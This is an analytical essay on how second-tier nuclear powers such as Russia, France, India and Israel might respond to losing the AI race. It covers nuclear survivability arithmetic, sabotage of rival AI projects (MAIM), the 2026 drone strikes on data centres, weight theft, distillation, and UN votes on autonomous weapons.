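With $p = 0.95$, the attacker has a 0.6% chance of destroying every launcher in a force of 100, but a 60% chance in a force of 10. The last column of the table shows the $p$ needed for a 90% chance of destroying every launcher.

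| Launchers | Chance that none survives if p = 0.95 | Average number of survivors | p needed for a 90% chance of destroying all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.05 | 90% |
| 3 | 86% | 0.15 | 96.5% |
| 10 | 60% | 0.5 | 99.0% |
| 30 | 21% | 1.5 | 99.6% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 5 | 99.9% |

Missile defence changes the picture, because the attacker no longer has to destroy everything on the ground. If a shield stops each warhead with probability $d$, and each launcher carries $m$ warheads, the chance that no warhead arrives is

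$$\left[\,p + (1-p)\,d^{\,m}\right]^n.$$

Suppose $d$ is 0.9, far better than any existing shield could achieve against a large attack. With 100 launchers carrying one warhead each, the shield raises the attacker's chance of escaping all retaliation from 0.6% to 61%. With four warheads per launcher, that chance falls to 18%. Extra warheads therefore help against a shield, though they don't make the launchers more likely to survive.

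The assumption of independence matters most, and it is probably false. Suppose that an attacker's new sensor has an even chance of working perfectly, in which case it finds every launcher, or fairly well, in which case it finds 90%. The average is still 95%. But the chance that none of 100 launchers survives is now

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.9^{100} \approx 50\%,$$

instead of 0.6%. Launchers can fail together for many reasons. They may use the same radio network, follow the same hiding routine, or make the same sound underwater. Adding more of the same kind then gives little protection. The bombers that Russia lost in 2025 are an example, since a single operation destroyed several of them at once.

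Correlation is bad for a cautious attacker too. If the sensor is the worse version, about ten launchers survive instead of five. The attacker couldn't find out which version it had without starting the war.

A submarine force's chance of surviving an attack depends on how many boats are at sea, however many missiles each one carries. France has four missile submarines and keeps at least one on patrol at all times, but those in port at Île Longue in Brittany are easy targets. If the Chinese claim of 5% survival were true and two French boats were at sea, an attacker would have a 90% chance of sinking both. Because the boats share a design and a home port, one breakthrough could expose them all. India has less experience than France of keeping missile submarines at sea, and Israel has few submarines and a territory smaller than Belgium's.

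A state with a small arsenal can protect itself better by having different kinds of launcher than by having more of one kind, because a method of finding submarines won't find a missile truck hidden in a tunnel. France is badly placed because it can launch only from submarines and aircraft. It closed its last missile silos in the 1990s and, as Pimpale notes, has no mobile launchers on land.

How much retaliation is enough to deter an attack is a political question. Most academics hold that destroying 90% of an enemy's weapons is pointless, because the other 10% would still devastate the attacker. American governments have long followed a different approach, known as damage limitation, on the reasoning that losing two cities is much better than losing twenty. If that approach prevails in Washington, AI could make American threats more credible long before a first strike could destroy an enemy's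 entire arsenal.

### Russia

Russia is the state best able to rely on nuclear weapons and has the most obvious reason to. In 2022, according to the last official count under New START, it had 540 deployed launchers carrying 1,549 warheads. The treaty, which limited US and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. Kofman cites an estimate that Russia could eventually put up to 60% more warheads on the missiles and bombers it has deployed. It would struggle to add launchers, since a missile submarine takes seven or eight years to build and the new Sarmat missile is years late. More warheads on the same launchers would help Russia against a missile shield but wouldn't give American planners any more targets to hit.

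Two new nuclear-powered weapons serve the same purpose. Burevestnik is a cruise missile with, in principle, almost unlimited range, and Poseidon is a torpedo meant for coastal cities. Both would avoid a shield designed to stop ballistic missiles in space, which makes them another asymmetric response like the one to Reagan, this time using nuclear weapons. Kofman describes them as a hedge against missile defences that the United States hasn't yet built, and expects Russia to deploy only a few.

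Russia's current nuclear doctrine, which Putin approved in November 2024, allows a nuclear response to a conventional attack that critically threatens the country's sovereignty or territorial integrity. The 2020 version required a threat to the existence of the state. The new doctrine keeps a clause about attacks on sites whose loss would hamper nuclear retaliation, which could presumably cover an AI-enabled cyberattack on the command system. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) draws attention to the doctrine's aim of keeping enemies unsure about the scale, time and place of any response. The Russian word for deterrence, *sderzhivanie*, is closer in meaning to "holding back" and includes acting early to restrain an opponent.

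Russia did not cite AI as a motive for any of this. The 2024 changes to its nuclear doctrine were mainly a warning to the countries arming Ukraine, and it began developing Burevestnik and Poseidon long before the present AI race. Russian officials do describe Western military AI as a threat, and they have long feared that a combined conventional and nuclear attack could disarm them. Analysts have reasonably connected these fears to the doctrine, but its published list of dangers includes missile defences, precision weapons and attack drones, not AI.

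*Lengthening the bridge* (Massicot, 2021) reviews articles from the journal *Military Thought*. Two retired Russian colonels imagined long-range missiles that would deliver AI-controlled combat robots, and thought these might be effective enough to make nuclear weapons unnecessary. A general on the staff and two colleagues disagreed, because nuclear weapons do more damage for the money. The war in Ukraine has since strengthened the general's case, because Russia has to rebuild its army with a weak economy and it is cheaper to rely on warheads it already owns. Russia also makes 500 to 600 Iskander-M missiles a year, up from about 72 before the war. These short-range missiles can carry nuclear warheads, so if Russia does use nuclear weapons to make up for losing in AI, the first signs will probably appear in its plans for a war in Europe.

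In November 2026, Putin named civil nuclear technology as Russia's advantage in AI, according to Lenta.ru's *Путин назвал преимущество России при развитии ИИ* (2026).

### France

France built its bomb on the idea that the weak can deter the strong. General Pierre Gallois and other French strategists argued in the 1950s and 1960s that France didn't need to match the Soviet Union. It only had to be able to do more damage than France was worth as a prize. If an attacker values the prize at $V$, expects retaliation with probability $r$, and would suffer damage $D$, then deterrence works when

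$$rD > V.$$

This formula does not require France to be as rich or as advanced as its enemy. A leading power's AI matters only if it lowers $r$, by finding French submarines or frightening the French president, or lowers $D$, by stopping French missiles. France's doctrine therefore suits a country that expects to lose a technological race and would need little rewriting.

In March 2026 Macron announced at Île Longue that France would increase its number of warheads and stop publishing the total. He also offered European allies a part in nuclear exercises and raised the possibility of stationing French nuclear aircraft on their territory for limited periods. He mainly cited Russia's threats, the growth of other arsenals and doubts about American protection. At most, analysts might infer that AI was also a motive. As the arithmetic above shows, the new warheads would help against better missile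 defences, but they wouldn't make French submarines harder to find.

Unlike Russia, France is also an ally of the United States, so its missiles would not help against an American cut-off. They could matter if Washington withdrew its protection, or if China gave Russia the means to track French submarines.

### India

India has promised since the late 1990s not to use nuclear weapons first, though its 2003 doctrine makes an exception for attacks with biological or chemical weapons. The promise makes it especially important that India's weapons can survive an attack, because India has committed itself to absorbing one before retaliating massively. A state prepared to strike first can threaten to use its weapons before it loses them. If Indian leaders came to believe AI could find their launchers, they would have a reason to weaken the promise. Rajnath Singh, the defence minister, said in 2019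 that future policy would depend on circumstances, but he didn't mention AI.

India's nuclear rival China is a leader in AI and has more than three times as many warheads. India is extending the range of its missiles and putting more of them on submarines. These steps would make sense as a response to Chinese AI, but India began them for other reasons, mainly China's growing arsenal and the need for a weapon that could survive a first strike.

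India is in the leader's position relative to Pakistan, which has about 170 warheads. India has more money, more satellites and far more AI researchers. An Indian system that tracked Pakistani launchers would frighten Pakistan for the same reasons that a Chinese one would frighten India, and Pakistan has not promised to refrain from using nuclear weapons first.

### Israel

Israeli governments say only that the country won't be the first to introduce nuclear weapons to the Middle East. Outside experts believe it can deliver them by aircraft and land-based missile, and perhaps by cruise missile from submarines. Israel has published no nuclear doctrine, so any claim that it is using nuclear weapons to compensate for weakness in AI is an inference.

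It would also be strange to infer that Israel's nuclear arsenal is meant to make up for losing in AI. Israel's regional enemies are behind it in AI, and the leading AI power is its closest ally. The arsenal is a last resort against the destruction of the state, and it would matter to the AI race only if a leading AI power armed or protected one of those enemies. In that case, secrecy might even be a disadvantage, because Israel can't easily explain what would make it use weapons it won't admit to having.

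| | Russia | France | India | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest weapons to find | submarines and mobile launchers | submarines | mobile launchers and submarines | possibly submarines |
| Promise not to strike first | none since 1993 | none | yes, with exceptions | no nuclear weapons admitted |
| Recent change | broader conditions for use; new delivery systems | more warheads; numbers now secret | longer-range missiles; more at sea | none declared |
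| Is AI a motive? | a stated worry, but an inferred motive for the doctrine | inferred | inferred | inferred, and doubtful |

None of the four has clearly turned to nuclear weapons to make up for losing in AI. But all of them have kept or improved forces that would be useful for that strategy, so they could adopt it quickly and with few visible signs.

### Would anyone believe the threat?

The leading state can win the AI race without invading anyone, by training better and better models and letting its economy and weapons pull ahead. No single step is worth a nuclear war to its rivals. A rival that lost 5% of its bargaining power each year would lose half of it in about fourteen years, but there would be no point at which a sane president would launch missiles. In the French formula, $r$ is close to zero for a training run, while $V$, the value that the leading state expects from superintelligence,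 might be enormous.

It is also harder to make a rival stop something than to deter it from starting, and scholars disagree about whether nuclear threats can make a rival stop at all. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes both sides. Some scholars doubt that such threats work, especially when the threatening state wants to change the status quo. The economist Thomas Schelling thought that a state could coerce its enemy by raising the risk of a war that neither side wanted. A ban on a rival's AI research would be a large change to the status quo. Automating the launch system might make a nuclear threat more believable, but it would obviously be less safe. A threat to sabotage data centres would be easier to believe than a nuclear threat of either kind.

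Another difficulty, Winter-Levy points out, is that everyone knows what a nuclear war would look like, but nobody knows what it would be like to live under another country's superintelligence. A government choosing between a certain catastrophe and an uncertain one will probably choose the uncertain one.

Defenders of nuclear deterrence can reply that a state can let the leader build whatever AI it likes and save its nuclear threat for a demand for territory or a change of government, rather than make one over a training run. The threat would be believable then because the weaker side could not have more at stake. North Korea has held out this way for two decades against enemies with far better technology. If power shifts slowly and the leader never makes such a demand, the weaker state loses wealth and influence but keeps its independence.

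This reply works only while the weapons can survive an attack. If the leader's progress also makes them easier to find, a state that waits for the final demand may have nothing left to threaten with. It would then have to decide earlier, on poor evidence, whether its deterrent was about to fail. It could build more launchers and decoys or put its forces on higher alert. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that nuclear powers in this position would have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of attack seriously. A large arsenal like Russia's gives a government time to build launchers and decoys, which is the safer choice. France, India and Israel have less time.

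## Would a losing state attack the leader's AI programme?

A state that can't credibly threaten nuclear war over a training run could threaten something smaller, such as sabotaging the data centre. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the leading states already face this threat and that it could keep the peace. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. No state is publicly known to have attacked a rival's AI programme to stop it from taking the lead, though drones have hit data centres in two wars this year.

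### The argument for MAIM

The argument starts from the assumption that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others. If the state lost control of the system, its rivals would also be in danger. So a rival would sabotage the project before it was finished, and could do so fairly easily. A leader that understood this wouldn't make an outright bid for dominance, because it would expect to lose the project.

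Hendrycks and colleagues list the possible attacks in order of escalation: spying, covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes and wider hostilities. They think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary. Their model for covert sabotage is Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant.

If a leader buried its data centres to protect them, construction would take three to five times as long as normal and the total cost would reach several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal staff could still get in. Hendrycks and colleagues advise against burial because a leader that made itself safe from sabotage would frighten everyone else. They compare this restraint to the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. They also want governments to tell one another what would provoke an attack, build large data centres far from cities, and accept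 inspections.

MAIM is less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests, because a saboteur would stop the project before it succeeded instead of punishing the leader afterwards. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that the threat of sabotage can deter the leader even if it doesn't know who the saboteur is, because a project that will probably fail is a bad investment.

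RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr object that a leader who halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. If winning is worth 100 to the leader and the project costs 5, the leader should race unless it is more than 95% sure that sabotage will succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that early, limited sabotage would make racing more expensive, and that a leader who kept going would reveal its intentions and justify stronger measures. Their reply is reasonable if the saboteur can keep escalating, but it implies that the threat of sabotage won't deter the leader unless the saboteur also threatens stronger action.

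### If the saboteur is Russia

The standard version of MAIM is about the United States and China. The United States could answer a Chinese attack by sabotaging China's own AI projects, and China could do the same in return, so each has a reason to hold back. The bargain changes if the saboteur is a second-tier power. Russia, for example, has no frontier project to lose, so the United States would have to retaliate in some other way.

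Russia also has less to offer in a settlement, because it has no frontier programme to slow down. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, describe the settlement that MAIM is supposed to lead to, in which the United States and China both slow down.

Above all, Russia would gain less from an attack than China would. If China stopped the American project, it could catch up or win, but if Russia stopped it, China would simply take the lead. Even if Russia set the American programme back two years, it would delay superintelligence by only about seven months, because China is only about that far behind. To gain more time, Russia would have to attack China as well, its most important partner. Russia might prefer a Chinese superintelligence to an American one, but it would then be making the Vassal's Wager with Beijing.

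France, India and Israel are even less likely saboteurs, because they buy their chips and models from the United States, and France and Israel also depend on it for protection. They could still have a motive, because as Hendrycks and Khoja point out, if a state handed AI research over to AI, even its allies would have reason for grave concern, since they too would suffer if that state lost control. But an ally can complain, bargain or withhold something the United States needs, all of which are much safer than sabotage.

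Russia is therefore the only one of the four that fits the role at all. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Theft would help Russia less than it would help China, since Russia has few chips to run a stolen model on.

### Seeing the project in time

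A rational government would launch a preventive attack only if it thought it could see the danger in time and stop the project, expected the delay to be worth the retaliation, and had no better option.

Satellite images can reveal data centres but not better algorithms. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) cites DeepSeek's R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model that surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Research is spread over many laboratories and sites, and a breakthrough might come faster than spies can report it. Spying could also raise tensions, because a government can't easily tell whether a foreign agent in its laboratories wants to monitor a project or copy it.

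It's also unclear what the spies should look for, since AI improves in small steps, as Wildeford and Delaney note. Hendrycks and colleagues would set the red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research on their successors. Hendrycks and Khoja add that in most projections superintelligence would follow months or years later, which would leave time to act. This red line is clearer than most that have been proposed, but AI coding agents already play a crucial role in building AI, as Rendall and colleagues observe, so people may stop doing the research gradually rather than on a particular day.

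Even a good intelligence service would raise mostly false alarms if real bids for dominance are rare. Suppose that the chance of a real bid in a given year is 5%, and that the service would notice it 80% of the time but would also raise a false alarm in 20% of the other years. The probability that an alarm is real is then

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.2} \approx 0.17.$$

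About five in six alarms would be false. If a weaker intelligence service noticed 60% of real bids and raised false alarms in 30% of the years without one, more than nine in ten of its alarms would be false. These numbers are made up, but most second-tier powers would be closer to the weaker service.

A government also has to believe that superintelligence is possible before it would attack a rival's programme to prevent it. According to IAPS, influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. If Putin really doubts the value of the newest AI, as he said in November, he has little reason to attack another country's data centres.

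*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the variables that make preventive war more or less likely and applies them to AI. The newsletter Import AI summarises the paper's answer as being that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. The newsletter concludes that advisers who explain to governments how powerful AI may become could also make an attack more likely.

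### Stopping the project

Russia could probably damage a frontier project. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most laboratories as remarkably lax, and the largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide.

Doing enough damage is much harder. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by one of MAIM's critics at RAND, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Russia would presumably have the same difficulty. Developers can also move their training to surviving sites, as Wildeford and Delaney point out, and rebuild the others.

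The growth of compute makes this worse for the attacker. If the leader's stock keeps growing at the world rate of about 3.3-fold a year, and an attack destroys a share $f$ of it while new chips arrive as planned, the stock is back at its old level after

$$t = \frac{\ln(1+f)}{\ln 3.3} \text{ years.}$$

The loss of chips alone would delay the leader by one month if an attack destroyed a tenth of them, four months if it destroyed half, and only seven months if it destroyed them all. The real delay would be longer, because the leader would also have to replace buildings and power connections. An attack on the chip factories could delay the leader by years, but most of the leading factories are in Taiwan, and attacking them would be more likely to start a world war than attacking almost any other target.

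Covert sabotage could waste the leader's time without destroying anything. Training runs often go wrong without any sabotage, so the leader might not realise it had been attacked. Undetected sabotage suits a state that only wants delay, but it can't deter anyone, because a leader that blames its own engineers will try again. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough to stop a programme.

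MAIM also works only if security at the laboratories stays within narrow limits. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, note that it would have to stop terrorists and criminals from stealing a model but still let rival governments watch and sabotage the project. They rate the risk of war as high in a world kept in balance by sabotage.

### Is the delay worth the retaliation?

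Let $L$ be what a state expects to lose if the leader succeeds. Let $q$ be the probability that the project is a real bid for dominance, $a$ the chance that an attack works, and $h$ the share of the loss that the delay would avoid. If retaliation costs $R$, the attack is worthwhile when

$$q \times a \times h \times L > R.$$

If $L = 100$, $q = 0.17$ as in the first example above, $a = 0.5$ and $h = 0.3$, the left side is about 2.6. The attack then makes sense only if the harm from retaliation would be less than about a fortieth of the loss the state fears. If the state were certain that the bid was real, the left side would rise to 15. A second-tier power has an especially low $h$, because the other leader would carry on.

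American retaliation could be severe. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile attack on American soil would be even more dangerous. Many of the Russian missiles that can reach Texas were built to carry nuclear warheads, and American radar crews couldn't tell if one was carrying a non-nuclear warhead instead. Russia's arsenal would limit the American response, but Washington could still retaliate with cyberattacks or arm Russia's enemies.

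Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They accept that a government might still take that risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, particularly if the rival's AI was clearly improving explosively.

For now, Russia also has better options than attacking. It can run Chinese open-weight models, and its nuclear weapons still protect it from conquest. The danger of an attack would be greatest if Russia lost both, for example if it could no longer obtain the best models just as American AI became able to find its submarines. In Copeland's terms, Russia's decline would then look both deep and inevitable.

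The calculation is different for a state already at war. Its enemy is already doing as much harm as it can or dares to, so one more attack by the state adds little to $R$. A data centre is then worth hitting for the same reasons as a refinery, whatever the attacker believes about superintelligence.

### Iran and the Amazon data centres

On 1 March 2026, early in the American and Israeli war against Iran, Iranian drones struck data centres run by Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services. They hit two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, according to *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune. *Amazon can't restore US cloud infrastructure in Bahrain, UAE after Iranian retaliation* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, describes the strikes as retaliation for the American and Israeli attack. That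 motive would apply to almost any valuable American property within range.

Iranian strikes did lasting damage to AWS data centres in Bahrain and the Emirates. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported in September that the Bahrain region was effectively offline after damage to several of its zones, which are separate groups of data centres, and that AWS could not restore data stored only in one of the three Emirati zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) also describes the loss as permanent. According to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, Amazon gave no timetable for recovery, and the Emirates were considering putting data centres underground.

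Three damaged sites are a small setback for Amazon, which has committed $220 billion to infrastructure this year. Only customers who had no copy elsewhere lost data permanently. A frontier developer would presumably keep copies of its model in several places, so a similar strike would destroy chips and delay its work, but the developer would still have the model.

The strikes do show a way around the distance problem. Iran's drones can't reach Texas but can reach the Gulf, where American companies are building AI data centres for the Emirates. An enemy of the United States could hit those sites without attacking American soil, which might make retaliation less severe. The host country would suffer much of the damage.

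### Ukraine and the Russian data centres

Russia began striking data centres in Ukraine in mid-September 2026, according to media reports cited in Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026). Russia's defence ministry claimed that the Ukrainian military used the centres, according to Sputnik's *Russian Forces Hit Data Centers Used by Ukraine's Military* (2026). Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026) reports a more mocking Russian description. In October, Ukrainian drones hit five large data centres in Russia within eleven days.

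| Date | Place | Owner or main user | Why it matters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October | Sasovo | Yandex | housed two of the company's three supercomputers | Fortune |
| 9 October | Kaluga | Yandex | its largest data centre, designed for 63 megawatts | Xinhua, citing the drone maker |
| 11 October | Vladimir | Yandex | one of its three main sites | Fortune |
| 14 October | Balakovo | Sber | planned home of Russia's biggest supercomputer, due in 2027 | KSL |
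| 18 October | St Petersburg | VKontakte | serves Russia's equivalent of Facebook | Fortune |

KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters report, describes the attacks as appearing to target Russia's hopes of matching American and Chinese AI. That is plausible, since four of the five sites listed belonged to Yandex or Sber. But when asked about the first strike, Volodymyr Zelensky gave a different reason, saying "We always respond in kind" (Hyatt, 2026, *We always respond in kind*). Ukraine also hit a finance ministry data centre that reportedly held tax records (Tom's Hardware, *Ukrainian drone attacks hammer Russia's finance ministry data center*), and had already been attacking refineries and the warehouses of online shops. It seems to have been attacking the Russian economy in general, including AI.

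Banking, ride-hailing and online shopping suffered lasting disruption, as did Yandex's voice assistant and AI chatbots. Arbitration courts reportedly had to postpone hearings. Sber said its systems were working normally. Neither company has said whether its supercomputers were damaged. Most experts quoted by the Associated Press expected repairs to take months, if not years, and the internet activist Mikhail Klimarev said the strikes set Russia far behind in the AI race. Yandex's supercomputers ran on Nvidia A100 chips, a 2020 model, and sanctions would make even these slow and expensive to replace.

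Russia was an unusually easy target. Yandex had rehearsed losing one of its six data centres, but lost three in four days, and Russia has too few air defences for such a large country. Russian law also requires companies to keep their data in the country, whereas Ukraine stores important data in allied countries. Yandex's largest data centre could draw only about 0.2% as much power as the world's AI data centres combined, so five successful strikes that may have crippled a second-tier power's AI industry would have done little damage to a leader's.

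These wars show that drones can reach data centres and disable them for months. They are poor evidence about whether a state would attack preventively, because Iran and Ukraine were already fighting and both described their strikes as retaliation. Ukraine also struck one of the states losing the AI race rather than the leader.

### Israel's attacks on nuclear programmes

Israel has attacked rivals' nuclear programmes for over forty years, so its record is better evidence of when states strike early and how much time they gain.

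| Target | Attack | State of the programme | Retaliation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak reactor, Iraq | air strike, 1981 | not yet running | none of note | reactor destroyed; secret weapons work grew |
| Al-Kibar reactor, Syria | air strike, 2007 | nearly finished | none | never rebuilt |
| Natanz, Iran | Stuxnet, about 2009–2010, widely attributed to Israel and the United States | enriching uranium | possibly some later cyberattacks | about 1,000 centrifuges lost; perhaps a year's delay or less |
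| Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, Iran | Israeli and American strikes, June 2025 | uranium close to weapons grade | missiles and drones fired at Israel; missiles at a US base in Qatar | estimates of the delay ran from a few months to two years |

Israel struck the Iraqi and Syrian reactors before they started up, partly because bombing a running reactor could spread radioactive material. Israel therefore had a deadline, and its spies could see it approaching. An AI project has no equivalent deadline, since a data centre looks much the same from above whether it is serving chatbots or training a superintelligence.

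The attack on Syria's nuclear programme is the clearest success. Syria had one reactor, built with North Korean help, and could not easily get another. The success of the attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor is more doubtful. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who studied Iraqi sources, argues that it led Saddam Hussein to start a secret nuclear weapons programme where none had existed, and that ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Other scholars think he would have sought a bomb anyway.

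Iran had thousands of trained people and several sites, so each attack only delayed its nuclear programme. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again eight months after the June 2025 strikes. A leader's AI programme is much more like Iran's nuclear programme than Syria's, and has far more money and many more sites than either. A saboteur should therefore expect to attack repeatedly, and each attack would give the leader more reason to hide its work and protect its data centres.

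Israel was also stronger than its targets, none of which had nuclear weapons, and it attacked them to keep them behind. Governments have been much more careful with stronger opponents. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and colleagues recall, but decided against it even though China had no bomb yet. A Russian attack on the American AI programme would be far bolder, because Russia would be striking a richer state that already has thousands of nuclear weapons, for a delay that might last only a few months.

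## How can a losing state spoil the race without force?

A state that doesn't dare attack a leader's data centres can still try to make the lead worth less, by copying what the leader sells or giving it away. It can also stop other states from agreeing on rules. These methods are cheap and often legal. Many governments would use them even if they had no wish to spoil the race, so it's hard to tell which ones are trying to.

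### Stedman's spoilers, and a test

The term "spoiler" comes from Stephen Stedman's *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (1997), a study of how civil wars end. It defines spoilers as leaders and parties who think a negotiated peace threatens their power, worldview and interests, and who use violence to undermine it. The National Academies' *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000) separates spoilers inside an agreement from those outside it. It also distinguishes limited spoilers, who want something specific, from total spoilers, who want everything, and greedy spoilers, whose demands grow when they have little to lose and shrink when they have a lot to lose.

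Other writers don't limit spoiling to violence. *Obstructing the Spoilers of Peace*, from the Israeli think tank INSS, points out that opponents of a peace deal who can't use force may work through institutions, legal mechanisms or the media. GSDRC's *Peace building and spoilers*, which summarises work by Edward Newman and Oliver Richmond, counts governments among possible spoilers and includes anyone who tries to delay a settlement. A second-tier power might do something similar about AI.

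But the wider definition covers too much. Nearly everything a follower does to catch up shrinks the leader's advantage, and any government that votes against a treaty helps to block it. A workable test is whether the government would still act if doing so did no damage to others. A state that would copy a model even if the leader lost nothing is acting out of ordinary self-interest. A state that blocks rules is a spoiler if it would keep others from adopting them even if it were exempt; otherwise it is protecting itself.

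The answers below are judgements, because nobody can test them by experiment and governments have mixed motives. "Spoiler" is not always a criticism here. Wrecking a peace settlement gets people killed, but many countries would be glad if an American or Chinese lead in AI became less valuable.

### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights, or trained parameters, has the model. If a frontier model has a trillion parameters stored at one byte each, the file is about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Running the model is harder because an H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single copy needs at least 13 chips. A state with 1,000 of them could run about 76 copies. The thief also doesn't learn how to train the next model.

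Public cases of a state stealing a frontier model's weights are hard to find, perhaps because a careful thief leaves few traces. In the best-documented AI theft, Linwei Ding, then a Google engineer, copied thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and the software that links them into supercomputers. An American jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. The espionage charges concerned benefit to China, a leader in the race, so the case is weak evidence of how second-tier powers behave.

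A losing state could spoil the race by stealing a leading model's weights and publishing them. Stealing them for its own use would usually not count as spoiling, since the thief mainly wants the model. Russia has too few chips to get much from an American model, but it could put the weights online and let everyone else run the model, including China. The United States would immediately lose much of its advantage, at least until its next model. Models also leak without any state's help, as when Meta's first LLaMA model appeared on a public forum in March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing it with selected researchers. There is no public evidence that a government has tried to steal and publish a frontier model.

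### Distillation

The evidence on distillation, in which a weaker model learns from a stronger one's answers, is much better, and nearly all of it is about China too. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million |
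| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 |

OpenAI had been making similar complaints about DeepSeek since January 2025. DeepSeek has denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs, but acknowledged that the web pages it trained on contained some. Anthropic's figures come from its own logs, and a company that sells a closed model has an interest in portraying its competitors as thieves. Still, the scale would be hard to explain as normal use.

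The accused were companies, and nothing in the accusations shows that Beijing ordered the copying. Each had an obvious commercial reason to want a better model cheaply, and would presumably have done the same if Anthropic had lost nothing. By the test, this is ordinary self-interest that happens to shrink a rival's lead. Google's threat researchers reported that month that companies and researchers worldwide had been trying to extract Gemini's abilities, but they had not seen government hacking groups attack frontier models directly.

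A second-tier power has less need to distil than these companies did. It can download a Chinese model, as T-Bank did with Qwen. Such a model may already contain whatever its developer learned from Claude, and the legal risk of distilling falls on someone else.

### Giving models away

An open-weight release can devalue a lead because it limits what the leader can charge. If the best closed model is worth $v_L$ to a customer and the best free one is worth $v_F$, the customer will pay no more for the closed model than

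$$v_L - v_F.$$

With $v_L = 100$ and $v_F = 80$, the limit is 20. A follower that publishes a model worth 70 changes nothing, because customers already have a better free one. To hurt the leader, it has to publish one worth more than 80.

The clearest case of devaluing a lead was in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, an open model that came close to OpenAI's best on reasoning tests. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors wondered whether AI would need so many chips. But Nvidia soon recovered, and demand for its chips kept growing. DeepSeek is also based in China, one of the two leading states.

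Second-tier developers also publish models. Mistral has released many of its models openly since 2023, with Macron's vocal support, and Sber published the weights of a large GigaChat model in November 2025. These have rarely been the best free models available, so they have done little to lower American prices. Neither company's releases pass the test for spoiling, because both serve other aims. Mistral's win it developers and customers who distrust American suppliers, which France would want whatever happened to OpenAI, and Sber is looking for export customers.

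The position would change if Chinese developers stopped publishing their models. The best free model would then age, $v_F$ would fall relative to $v_L$, and a French or Korean model might become the one that holds prices down. A group of second-tier governments could fund such a model as insurance. This would be hedging if they did it to keep their own access cheap, and spoiling only if they cared more about what the leaders lost.

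### Russia and autonomous weapons

Blocking rules takes far fewer resources than copying models, and the evidence on blocking does concern second-tier powers. The UN General Assembly has voted every year since 2023 on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Its resolutions aren't binding, but the votes show which states support a treaty. The counts below for 2023 and 2024 come from Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) and a second Human Rights Watch release from December 2024. The 2025 counts come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

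| Vote | Subject | For | Against | Abstaining | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | autonomous weapons | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| December 2024 | autonomous weapons | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| December 2025 | autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| December 2025 | military AI in general | 167 | 5 | 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
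| December 2025 | AI in nuclear command systems | 118 | 9 | 44 | Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |

Of the four states, only Russia opposed all five. India opposed the autonomous weapons text in 2023, abstained in 2024, and neither opposed nor abstained in 2025. Israel abstained in 2024 and opposed the text in 2025, when the United States also turned against it. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the American delegation said the text on military AI risked starting down a path towards a "global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. The United States had supported a similar text a year earlier.

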